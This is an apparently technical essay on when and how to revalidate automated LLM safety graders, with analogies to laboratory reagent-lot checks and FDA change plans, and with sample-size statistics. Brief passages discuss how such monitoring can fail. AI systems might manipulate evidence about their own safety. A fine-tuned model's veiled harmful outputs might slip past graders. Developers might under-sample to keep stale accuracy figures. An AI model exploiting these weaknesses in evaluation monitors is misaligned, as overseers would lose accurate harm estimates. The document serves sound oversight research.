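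It is safer to base the critical difference on the decision being made. Suppose a safety case depends on a harm rate under 1.5% and the current estimate is 1%. With the usual grader, an unnoticed fall in specificity of about 0.44 percentage points would raise the estimate to 1.5%, so that is the critical difference for specificity.

Nine samples are too few to detect a change of that size in a grader. Each progesterone sample gives a number, so a 14% shift appears in every sample. If a yes-or-no grader's specificity falls by 0.44 percentage points, its verdict changes on only about one in 225 harmless outputs. Testers can use EP26's reasoning but not its sample sizes, and a later section calculates how many samples they need.

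### Did small comparisons catch bad lots?

Before adopting EP26, the laboratory that Tao and colleagues studied tested five patients' samples with each new lot and accepted the lot if at least four of the five differences were within the laboratory's limits. When the researchers applied the EP26 limits to records from 2019, all 32 comparisons passed under both methods. This suggests that those lots were acceptable, but it doesn't show that either method would catch a bad one. Only 62 of the 245 old tests (25%) used samples near a concentration at which doctors make decisions, and most of the comparisons used a single sample.

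A hospital in Nanjing did receive a bad lot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, describe how a technician began using a new lot of creatinine reagent without comparing it with the old one. Both control samples looked normal. Staff became suspicious because several patients' results didn't match their symptoms or their earlier results. They then tested 20 patients' samples with both lots:

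| Sample | Change with the new lot |
|---|---|
| First control | −0.3% |
| Second control | −1.0% |
| 20 patients' samples, average | +34% |
| Patient with the lowest creatinine | +118% |
| Patient with the highest creatinine | +0.5% |

Half of the 20 samples exceeded the accepted error of 12%. The hospital also required a five-sample check, which the technician had skipped. Whether that check would have caught the problem depended more on which samples staff picked than on how many. The bad lot would have passed about 15% of the time if they had picked five of these 20 samples at random, and every time if they had picked five from the seven with the most creatinine, because the fault mainly affected low concentrations.

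The controls failed because manufacturers' processing of control material can make it react differently from fresh blood. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found such mismatches too common for controls to show whether a new lot gives patients consistent results. Tao and colleagues add that suppliers who sell control material with a reagent may adjust the material to work with each new lot. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises against approving a lot based on a single control material and recommends using samples from at least three patients.

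A stored labelled set can fail in the same way once the tested system's writing changes. Fresh outputs from the current system correspond to patients' samples.

The Nanjing laboratory could also have noticed the problem by tracking the median of its patients' results. With the old lot, the median creatinine level had stayed between 61 and 70 micromoles per litre every day for a month. On the day the lot changed, it was 102. This kind of monitoring works well in a hospital because the mix of patients hardly changes from day to day. A grader's flagged rate is harder to interpret because developers keep changing the tested system to change that rate.

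Even a good comparison between neighbouring lots can miss the gradual drift that worries British banking supervisors. If five successive lots each read 5% higher than the one before, every lot would pass a 10% limit, but results would end up 28% too high. AI safety testers can avoid this more easily than laboratories can, because text doesn't spoil as blood samples do, so they can rerun every new grader on the original outputs.

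### Agreeing on a change before making it

Laboratories check a new lot after it arrives, but makers of medical devices that use AI can agree on the checks for later changes when the device is authorised. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This could mean repeated applications for software that is regularly retrained, so a law of December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

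The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol that says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with the results that the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

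A testing team could write a similar plan for its grader, for example to cover a move to the next release of the same grader model. The team would run both versions on the stored set and on a fresh labelled sample from the current system. It might require the new version to have a specificity of at least 0.975 and a sensitivity of at least 0.88, and its sensitivity on chemical weapons to fall by no more than a stated margin. If the new version failed any of these requirements, the team would keep the old one. As with Canada's rule for banks, the team would set these limits before seeing any results.

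Such a plan covers only the changes its writers foresaw, and it depends on their controlling when those changes happen. A device manufacturer decides when to release an update, but the provider of a hosted grader may change the model before the testing team has run any tests. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but a testing team would have to find its own independent reviewer.

### Which practices carry over

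Some of the comparisons in the table don't hold because harm is a judgement, while a chemical concentration is a physical quantity. Others don't hold because AI companies intend each new model to be different, while manufacturers try to make every reagent lot the same. Red teams also rewrite their prompts when they meet a new filter, but blood samples don't change in response to the assay.

| In the laboratory | For a grader | Does the comparison hold? |
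|---|---|---|
| Establishing the accuracy of an in-house test | Measuring a new grader against human labels | Yes |
| Using a test on a new kind of sample | Grading a new model's outputs | Yes |
| Changing the cutoff | Changing the threshold | Yes |
| Borrowing an identical instrument | Using the same grader model from another provider | Yes |
| Running positive and negative controls | Rerunning stored harmful and harmless outputs | Partly: one of each is too few, and old outputs may not resemble new ones |
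| Testing patients' samples with both reagent lots | Running both graders on current outputs | Partly: without labels, this measures only agreement |
| Receiving a new reagent lot | Receiving a new version of the grader model | Partly: a new version may differ far more than a new lot |
| Following a predetermined change control plan | Following a written plan for grader updates | Partly: no regulator reviews it, and a provider may act first |
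| Calibrating against a known concentration | Adjusting a threshold against human labels | **Fails:** harm has no physical standard |
| Verifying low, middle and high values | Checking mild, moderate and severe outputs | **Fails** for yes-or-no graders; partly holds for graders that give scores |
| Verifying calibration every six months | Revalidating every six months | **Fails:** the interval was set for laboratory instruments |
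| Using EP26's 3 to 12 samples | Labelling 3 to 12 outputs | **Fails:** a verdict carries far less information than a concentration |

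## Which changes require full, partial or no revalidation

AI developers, like banks and laboratories, have rules about when to repeat checks, but the developers' rules mostly cover the model being tested. A developer could follow them, rerun every safety test after each update, and still correct the results with the same outdated accuracy figure for its grader.

### What AI rules ask developers to test again

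The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary and helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission explains on its page about the Code that the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter.

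A company that signs must assess a model's risks in full before putting it on the market. It must do so again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
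- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments undermine the tests' external validity (how well they predict behaviour outside the test), or suggest for some other reason that the assessment is materially inaccurate.
- A condition has occurred that the company itself listed in advance as one that would invalidate its case.

If a deliberate change to the model prompts a new assessment, the company must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

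All of these trigger new tests of the model. None mentions a grader, although the fourth would apply if a company learned that its grader had become unreliable. The Code also requires full assessments to have internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as possible within the test and free of faults in method. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the suggested ways to show this include large samples, close inspection of outputs and reports of how far human labellers agree. The list is only illustrative, but it doesn't include measuring a grader's error rates. An outdated accuracy figure arguably breaches the requirement, but the Code contains no explicit duty to re-measure a grader's accuracy.

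Some of the Code's provisions could even help keep an old accuracy figure in use. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose themselves, such as after a certain amount of training. The Code gives automated tests as an example and exempts all these lighter tests from its standards of rigour. The six-monthly report isn't due if the model hasn't changed, even if the grader has. Companies may also reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". Such reuse is sensible and leaves room for partial revalidation, but a company could carry an accuracy figure from one report to the next without anyone asking whether it still applies.

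The AI Office can check a grader only to a limited extent from the reports. The company must describe how it scored each relevant test and supply at least five random inputs and outputs. With the grader from the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98) and a harm rate of 1%, five random outputs have only a 10% chance of including at least one grading error. The AI Office can ask for more samples. A company could make the check much easier by publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity next to each harm rate, with the date and validated scope of the measurement.

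Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Anthropic must also track and report any noticeable difference between its current safeguards and those in the last report. The policy covers changes to the model and its safeguards, but it doesn't require Anthropic to measure the accuracy of automated graders.

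In the policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI can automate research consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Language-model graders already produce some safety evidence, so a grader built from the same family of models as the system under test deserves particular care, even if its accuracy on old outputs is high.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated evaluations to keep pace. Experts still carry out "deep dives", which the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes as less frequent. If the automated evaluations use graders, the same grader may judge several versions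 of a model between expert reviews.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template framework based on the EU Code (METR, 2025). The template includes a section for listing the events that trigger light or full testing of a model, and a developer could also list there the events that trigger revalidating its grader.

### A table of triggers

The choice is between three levels of work:

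- *No revalidation:* the testers keep the old accuracy figures and write down why they still apply.
- *Partial revalidation:* the testers run a new grader on the stored labelled set, for instance, or buy labels for one group of outputs, such as those in a new language.
- *Full revalidation:* people label a fresh sample of the current system's outputs, and the testers use it to measure both of the current grader's error rates.

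The table lists the minimum revalidation each change requires. In the last column, "evidence" means researchers have measured the effect in language-model graders or in the people who label for them. "Analogy" means the entry is based on practice in banks or laboratories, and "reasoning" means it follows from how the change works.

| Change | Error rate at risk | Are stored labels still usable? | Least sufficient check | Basis |
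|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both | Only for comparing graders | **Full** | Evidence |
| Fine-tune | Both, perhaps in opposite directions | Only for comparing graders | **Partial:** re-measure specificity on fresh outputs; full if it has moved | Reasoning, with evidence from restyled text |
| System prompt | Both | Only for comparing graders | **Partial:** as for a fine-tune; if it changes what is allowed, treat it as a new rule | Reasoning, with evidence from restyled text |
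| Input filter | Both, hard to predict | Yes, if testers kept the prompts | **Partial:** recount on stored outputs whose prompts still pass; label outputs from rewritten prompts | Reasoning |
| Output filter | Sensitivity falls, specificity probably rises | Yes, if testers kept the raw responses | **Partial:** recount on stored responses that still pass; label new text if the filter rewrites answers or attackers adapt | Reasoning |
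| Tools | Both | Only for conversations without tools | **Full** | Reasoning |
| Sampling settings | Unclear for each output; specificity for each prompt if attempts increase | Partly | **Partial:** label a small fresh sample; recalculate errors per prompt | Reasoning |
| Test prompts, attacks or language | Both | Yes for the old groups, no for the new one | **Partial:** label the new group | Evidence |
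| Grader model | Both | Yes | **Partial:** rerun the stored set, counting each type of harm separately; add a modest fresh sample | Evidence, mostly from other tasks |
| Grader's provider | Both | Yes | **Partial:** rerun the stored set | Analogy with a borrowed laboratory instrument |
| Grader prompt | Both | Yes | **Partial:** rerun a part of the stored set that nobody used to write the prompt | Evidence, from other tasks |
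| Grader threshold | One improves as the other worsens | Yes | **Partial:** apply the new threshold to saved scores | Reasoning |
| Rule definition | Both | Partly | **Partial:** reread the labels that the new rule could overturn, then rerun the grader | Reasoning, with evidence that graders may ignore a new rule |
| Human labellers | The measured values of both | In doubt | **Partial:** new labellers reread some stored outputs without seeing the old labels | Evidence from a small study |

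A fine-tune gets a lighter check than a new base model, covering only specificity, because specificity takes fewer labels to measure than sensitivity. When 1% of outputs are harmful, nearly every randomly chosen output is harmless, so almost every label can be used to estimate specificity. A change in specificity may also be an early sign that sensitivity has fallen. When Eiras and colleagues turned outputs into stories, specificity changed for all four judges, so checking it alone would have revealed a problem with each. That was only one change of style, though, and another might reduce sensitivity without affecting specificity. If a safety test looks for rare and very serious outputs, such as weapon designs, testers should re-measure sensitivity after a fine-tune as well.

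Five changes should count as material even if their visible effect is small: a new base model, new tools, a new language or family of attacks, a new grader model, and a new rule definition. A check without labels can miss a loss of accuracy after each of them, as in the earlier example where the grader got worse but the flagged rate stayed the same. The list resembles the European list of changes that always need a bank supervisor's permission.

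Some changes need no revalidation. Testers who grade the model's raw responses can keep their grader's accuracy figures when the developer updates an output filter. They can also keep them after adding test prompts drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. A website redesign doesn't require revalidation if the model receives the same input and writes the same kind of output.

### From a logged change to a decision

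The procedure has four steps:

1. *Log the change.* The testers record the date, what changed and which part of the validated scope it affects. They include changes that other companies make, such as a provider's update to the grader model, and changes that seem trivial.
2. *Compare it with the validated scope.* If the grader, system under test, safeguards, test prompts and rule are all the same as before, the old figures stand. If the change is one of the five that always count, the testers go straight to the check in the table.
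3. *Run a cheap check.* For any other change, they look for a visible effect, using stored labels or none.
4. *Choose the level of revalidation.* The cheap check can show that a change needs more work than the table suggests. It can justify less only if it puts a limit on how far the error rates could have moved. The testers record the choice and the reason for it, including a choice to do nothing.

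A small edit to the grader's prompt shows how a check without labels can set such a limit. Suppose the old and new versions of the grader disagree on a share *d* of the same current outputs. Their flagged rates then differ by at most *d*. If the testers go on using the old error rates, the corrected harm rate can therefore move by no more than

*d* / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With 10 disagreements in 10,000 outputs, *d* is 0.1%, so for the usual grader the harm rate can change by at most 0.11 percentage points. This assumes the old version's error rates still hold for the current outputs.

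Specificity can also change by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if all 10 disagreements concern harmless outputs, because there are 9,900 harmless outputs. Sensitivity can change more, falling from 0.90 to 0.80 if the new version misses 10 harmful outputs that the old one caught. Reading ten outputs takes little time, so someone should do it before the team decides to do nothing more.

No such limit exists when the system under test changes, because the old and new systems write different answers to the same prompts. Testers can compare the two systems' flagged rates, the share of answers that open with an apology, and the layout of the answers. A shift in any of these is a reason to collect new labels, but the lack of a shift shows little, since a model could replace blatant harmful answers with veiled ones without affecting any of these measures. The table therefore requires some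 fresh labels after every fine-tune.

### Adding up small changes

Suppose the team edits the grader's prompt six times, and each version disagrees with the one before on 10 of 10,000 outputs. Each edit can change the estimated harm rate by at most 0.11 percentage points, so the team keeps the old accuracy figures each time. But the latest version may disagree with the original on as many as 60 outputs. If all 60 are new false flags, correcting with the old figures gives an estimated harm rate of about 1.7% when the true rate is still 1%. A safety case that relies on a rate under 1.5% would then appear to have failed, even though the tested system hasn't changed.

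Comparing the new version directly with the validated one is also more accurate than adding up the disagreements between successive versions, because a later edit may undo an earlier one. This takes only computing time, as long as the team can still run the validated version or has saved its verdicts on outputs that the new version can grade.

The effects of changes to the tested system are harder to add up. Each fine-tuned version produces text that nobody has labelled, and the combined effect of two changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this kind of interaction between models and attacks. The team can't calculate a running total, so it needs a simpler limit, such as a full revalidation after a fixed number of fine-tunes and prompt edits.

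Anthropic once had a limit of this kind for testing its models. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute counts both computing power and more efficient training methods. Under either condition, a series of updates that were each too small to matter alone could together trigger an assessment. The current version relies on a report every three to six months and on the company's judgement of whether a model is "significantly more capable".

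No research has established how many fine-tunes it takes to make a grader's accuracy figure unreliable, so any limit a team sets will be partly arbitrary. Whatever the limit, only a full revalidation should reset the count. If a partial revalidation also reset it, a team that re-measured only specificity after every fine-tune might never notice a slow loss of sensitivity.

### A fine-tune and a new grader in one release

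Developers often make several changes at once. Suppose a release includes a fine-tuned model and an upgraded grader. The old grader flagged 288 of 10,000 outputs from the old model, and the new grader flags 200 of 10,000 outputs from the new one. The flagged rate may have fallen by almost a third because the model became safer, because the graders differ, or because the new model's outputs are harder to grade.

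To find out, the testers send the same test prompts to both models and run both graders on both sets of outputs, which gives four combinations. Before anyone buys a label, they have these counts:

| Outputs flagged per 10,000 | Old model's outputs | New model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 288 | 268 |
| New grader | 193 | 200 |

The new grader flags far fewer outputs from either model, so most of the fall in flagged outputs comes from the grader upgrade. After the fine-tune, the old grader flags slightly fewer outputs and the new one slightly more, so flags alone don't show whether the fine-tuned model does more harm.

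The old model's outputs already have reference labels, so the testers need labels only for the new model's outputs. For simple arithmetic, suppose people label all 10,000. (The next section deals with how many a real team would need.) They find 150 harmful outputs, compared with 100 from the old model:

| | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
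| Old grader, old outputs | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 0.90 | 0.980 |
| New grader, old outputs | 94 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 0.94 | 0.990 |
| Old grader, new outputs | 120 of 150 | 148 of 9,850 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| New grader, new outputs | 126 of 150 | 74 of 9,850 | 0.84 | 0.992 |

The grader upgrade raises sensitivity by four points on both sets of outputs and halves the false flags. Fine-tuning the model lowers both graders' sensitivity by ten points, so the new model's harmful outputs are harder to recognise. It also raises the true harm rate from 1% to 1.5%. The flagged rate fell because the upgraded grader made fewer false flags, which hid the increase in harm.

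The harm rate that the testers report depends on which accuracy figures they use to correct the new flagged rate of 2%:

| Accuracy figures used in the correction | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|
| Old grader on old outputs | 0% |
| New grader on old outputs | 1.1% |
| New grader on new outputs | 1.5% |

Testers who forgot about the grader upgrade would report no harm. Those who reran the new grader on the stored set but did nothing else would conclude that the fine-tune had made almost no difference. Only the last row gives the true rate, which violates a commitment to stay under 1.5%.

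Running the old grader on the new outputs is useful even though the developer has already decided to replace it, because doing so requires no extra labels and shows whether going back would help. Here it wouldn't, because the old grader does worse than the new one on the new outputs too. If the old grader had kept its sensitivity of 0.90, the new grader would have been poorly suited to this model, and the testers could have gone back to the old one until somebody fixed the problem.

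The method requires the old grader to still be available. Both models must also be tested on the same prompts, because a difference in prompts could look like an effect of the fine-tune. A real sample would leave more doubt than the table suggests. Even with 150 harmful outputs, the new grader's advantage on the new model comes from only six of them.

### The cost of checking every change

Developers might object that they change their systems too often to revalidate a grader each time. Jain and colleagues estimated that labelling one more model's feedback on student programs would take about 40 hours. Doing that for one change a week would take 2,080 hours a year, a full-time job for one person. Safety labels could cost much more, since harmful outputs are rare and some need an expert to judge them.

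Following the table takes fewer hours, because many changes need no new labels. Suppose 26 of the year's 52 changes affect only the grader's prompt, its threshold or an output filter, and can be checked with stored labels. Another 20 are fine-tunes and system prompt edits that take 10 hours each, and 6 are new base models or tools that take the full 40. The total is 440 hours, about a fifth of the original figure. These numbers are invented, and a team that often changes its base model would save less.

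Developers can also combine several changes in one release and revalidate once. The resulting accuracy figure is valid for the release, and the team needs to work out which change caused what only if the result is bad and it wants to know what to fix. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for designing, running and analysing most tests of a model. Several people could label a sample in that time.

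Experience supports part of the objection. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the policy's changelog, it adds that the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. This is a company's account of why it relaxed its own rule, and it concerns tests of models, not graders. Still, hurried labellers make mistakes, and a new accuracy figure based on bad labels may be less reliable than an older one based on careful labels.

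The objection is strongest for urgent repairs. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to update its filters regularly and to retrain them quickly when someone discovers a new jailbreak. A developer in that position should install the retrained filter without waiting three weeks for experts to label outputs, because it needs to revalidate the grader only before claiming a harm rate. Until the testers have re-measured the grader, they can withdraw the old harm rate or report one with a warning. A team that can't afford the labels at all can do the same, and make a weaker claim.

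### Who decides what is material

The other objection is that developers will use the word "material" to excuse themselves. The EU Code uses it in most of its triggers, and the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy doesn't define it. Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last. A company that wants to release a product next week has an incentive to conclude that a change is too small to matter, and its staff may sincerely believe it.

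The objection succeeds against any test that leaves the decision entirely to the developer when the change arrives. It has less force if the developer fixes the rules beforehand, as makers of medical devices do in their change plans. Outsiders can check whether a release contains a new base model, so the list of changes that always count leaves little room for argument. For other changes, the developer can set a numerical limit on how far the harm rate may rise or fall.

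The EU Code already offers a way to make such rules binding. A company must state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. One condition could be that the grader's specificity on current outputs drops below 0.976. If that happened, the company would have to update its report and repeat the full assessment. Another condition should be that the company has fine-tuned the model without re-measuring the grader. Otherwise, it could avoid triggering the first condition by not measuring specificity again.

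Outsiders also need to see decisions not to revalidate. Under the Code, companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, which could include the log of skipped revalidations. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Such a reviewer could confirm that someone had filled in the log without learning whether the changes marked "immaterial" were in fact immaterial.

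A better test is to pick some of the skipped changes at random and revalidate the grader for those. Suppose a team skipped 40 revalidations in a year and was wrong to skip 10 of them. If a reviewer picks four at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one of those four is a revalidation the team should have done. The reviewer would need to choose soon after each change, while the team can still run the system and grader as they were. A random check wouldn't reveal whether the developer had set its limit too high in the first place, but the developer would at least have had to put the limit in writing, where others could dispute it.

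## How many labelled outputs a revalidation needs

The number of labels needed depends on how far the grader's error rates could move before the safety claim became false. Suppose a developer promises a harm rate of at most 1%. Its automated grader, with a sensitivity (q1) of 0.90 and a specificity (q0) of 0.98, flags 2.4% of outputs. The correction formula gives a harm rate of about 0.45%, less than half the limit, so the promise seems to hold.

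The table shows what the same flagged rate would mean if the grader's true error rates were different:

| True sensitivity | True specificity | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.45% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.59% |
| 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.00% |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.02% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.57% |

The developer's promise would still hold if sensitivity fell by about 48 percentage points, which is more than half its value. But a rise of only half a point in specificity would break the promise, because fewer of the flags would be false alarms and more would be real harm. Testers therefore need a very precise figure for specificity, so many of the outputs they label must be harmless.

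### From a margin of error to a number of labels

To measure a rate q to within a margin d either way, people need to label about

n = z²q(1 − q)/d²

outputs, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Testers apply the formula twice, to harmful outputs for sensitivity and to harmless outputs for specificity. A sensitivity near 0.90, measured to within five points, takes 139 harmful outputs. A specificity near 0.98, measured to within half a point, takes about 3,000 harmless ones.

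Harmless outputs are easy to find, but people have to read the outputs to identify the harmful ones. If 2% are harmful, finding 139 takes about 6,950 randomly chosen outputs on average. About half of all samples that size would contain fewer than 139, so a team that wants to be 95% sure of reaching 139 needs about 8,000 outputs. At the example's harm rate of 0.45%, finding 139 takes more than 30,000 labels on average.

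The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. If the grader catches 27 of 30 harmful outputs, the formula gives an interval from 0.79 to 1.01, although the rate cannot exceed 1. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 0.73 to 0.98.

When a grader makes no mistakes on a sample of n labelled outputs, the rule of three puts its true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A grader that catches all 100 harmful outputs in a sample probably misses fewer than 3% of harmful outputs overall.

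*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for language-model "scanners" that look for faults in AI benchmarks. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, it calls for about 75 transcripts read by people, or about 120 read by a scanner, with no fault found. The rule of three gives 60 for a perfect reader. Dividing 60 by the assumed sensitivities, 80% for people and 50% for scanners, gives 75 and 120.

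Mohl and colleagues also found few clear faults in ordinary transcripts, so they planted artificial ones to help develop the scanners and excluded these from the final accuracy figures. Safety testers who write their own harmful examples should also exclude them from these figures, because planted examples may be easier for a grader to recognise than real ones.

An adequate overall sample can still be too small for the kinds of harm that matter most. If 10 of the harmful outputs concern chemical weapons and the grader catches nine, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity on that group runs from 0.55 to nearly 1. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points for each of ten kinds of harm would take about 1,400 harmful outputs in total.

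### Testing for a change

A team may only want to know whether an error rate has moved. To detect a change from p0 to p1, it needs about

n = [z_a√(p0(1 − p0)) + z_b√(p1(1 − p1))]² / (p0 − p1)²

outputs. With z_a = 1.645, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed in the direction of interest. With z_b = 0.84, it has a power of 80% to detect a change of the stated size. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 69 harmful outputs.

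This calculation treats 0.90 as a fixed standard, perhaps one written into a contract. If 0.90 is itself an estimate, the old and new figures are both uncertain, and the team needs about 157 harmful outputs in each sample. If the original sample had only 100, the team needs well over 200 new ones.

| Change to detect | Labels needed against a fixed standard | Labels needed in each of two samples |
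|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | 69 harmful | 157 harmful |
| Specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 | 1,400 harmless | 3,000 harmless |
| Specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.985 | 4,400 harmless | 8,500 harmless |

The last row shows the change that would break the developer's promise, but a team that tests only for a decline in accuracy would never look for it.

If the grader changes, the old and new versions can grade the same outputs, which takes fewer labels than using a separate sample for each. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the exact one-sided McNemar test for comparing a model with a compressed or otherwise optimised version. The test counts only the items on which the two versions disagree. Suppose that, of all harmful outputs, the new grader misses 12% that the old one caught and catches 2% that the old one missed. Its sensitivity is then ten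 points lower. Detecting that fall takes about 85 harmful outputs, compared with 157 in each of two separate samples.

Even a large difference can fall short of statistical significance. Suppose a new grader misses eight harmful outputs that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. Under the test, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad 5.5% of the time. This is above the usual 5% limit, so the new grader passes.

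### Why passing a small test proves little

Suppose a grader's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, and the team checks it on 20 harmful outputs. An exact test at the 5% level finds a significant drop only if the grader misses five or more. The grader will miss four or fewer 63% of the time, and the team will then report "no significant difference". That result mostly reflects the small sample, and a team that wanted to keep its old accuracy figure could make it more likely by labelling fewer outputs.

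A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't unacceptably worse than an old one, reverses the burden of proof. The testers first decide how much loss they can tolerate, for instance a drop in sensitivity to 0.80. They then assume that the grader is at or below that limit, and keep it only if the labels are strong enough evidence to reject the assumption. A small sample therefore makes it harder for a team to keep its grader. With 83 harmful outputs, the grader may miss at most 10, and one whose sensitivity is still 0.90 will pass about 80% of the time. With only 20, it may not miss any, so the same grader would pass just 12% of the time.

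For the developer's promise, the testers also need to show that specificity is still below 0.985, which takes about 4,000 harmless outputs. Requiring the grader to pass both tests doesn't raise the 5% risk of accepting a bad grader. But if a good grader has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 64% chance of passing both, so the team may want larger samples.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) applies non-inferiority testing to software updates. Its method certifies that a new model's error rate exceeds the old one's by less than a chosen tolerance, and it requires labels only for inputs on which the two models disagree. In replayed data streams, audits that needed any labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. More than half of the harmless updates needed no labels.

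The guarantee covers models that choose from fixed answers, so it applies to a new grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts on the same outputs, but not to a new tested model that writes different text. Testers would also need a separate error tolerance for harmful outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful and sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.45, the grader's overall error rate rises by only 0.45 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of half a percentage point.

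### How uncertain error rates affect the harm rate

The margins for sensitivity and specificity combine into a margin for the harm rate. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate θ:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n graded outputs, m0 is the number of harmless outputs with labels and m1 the number of harmful ones. (Harm is again the positive case here, the reverse of their coding.)

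Suppose the grader reads 10,000 outputs, and people have labelled 3,000 harmless and 139 harmful ones. The 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.45% plus or minus 0.66 percentage points. Its upper end is 1.1%, so the labels don't establish the promised 1% limit. About 73% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, about 27% from chance variation in the flagged rate, and about 0.2% from uncertainty about sensitivity.

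The certification test that Feng and colleagues propose leads to the same result. If the testers knew the grader's error rates exactly, a flagged rate below 2.60% would certify a harm rate under 1%. With error rates estimated from these labels, the limit drops to 2.38%, and the observed 2.40% narrowly fails. Feng and colleagues use the term "oracle gap" for the loss of power from estimating the error rates. Running the grader on 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would raise the limit to 2.45% without any new labels, and the system would pass.

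If testers can choose how many labels of each kind to collect, they can use the variance formula to divide them. In this example, the formula gives about 102 harmless outputs for every harmful one. Lee and colleagues also offer a simpler rule, m0 ≈ (1/p − 1)√κ · m1, where κ is (1 − q0)/(1 − q1). It gives only about 18 to one because it uses the flagged rate in place of the harm rate. This substitution makes little difference when the grader makes few mistakes compared with the number of positive cases, but here the flagged rate is five times the harm rate.

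The share p and the error rates also need to be coded the same way. A tester who enters the harmful share as p but leaves the error rates as Lee and colleagues define them would label 91 harmful outputs for every harmless one.

### When people should label the outputs directly

If a team is buying thousands of labels, it could use them to estimate the harm rate directly and leave the grader out. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the two approaches. Their formula gives the ratio of labels needed for a direct estimate to labels needed for measuring a grader's error rates, at equal precision:

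η = θ(1 − θ)(q0 + q1 − 1)² / [θ√(q1(1 − q1)) + (1 − θ)√(q0(1 − q0))]²

A ratio above 1 favours the grader. For the usual grader at a harm rate of 0.45%, the ratio is 0.18, so direct labelling needs less than a fifth as many labels as the grader does. The formula makes the grader look better than it is, because it leaves out the work of searching for harmful outputs to label.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, the grader saved labels in 6 of 56 pairings, and the best ratio was 1.45. On a benchmark with images, it saved none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet its ratio was 0.25. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers. None beat direct labelling, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

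These results concern a single estimate. Measuring a grader's error rates can still pay off if they stay stable over many later batches.

If the true harm rate is 0.45%, people would need to label about 1,600 randomly chosen outputs to have an 80% chance of showing directly that the rate is below 1%, as the developer promised. Testers can reduce that number by using the grader's verdicts to decide which outputs people read.

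### Sampling by the grader's verdict

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random samples give unbiased but very variable estimates when faults are rare. Ideally people would read only the faulty items, but they need labels to identify them, so the grader's verdict is a useful substitute for deciding which items to read.

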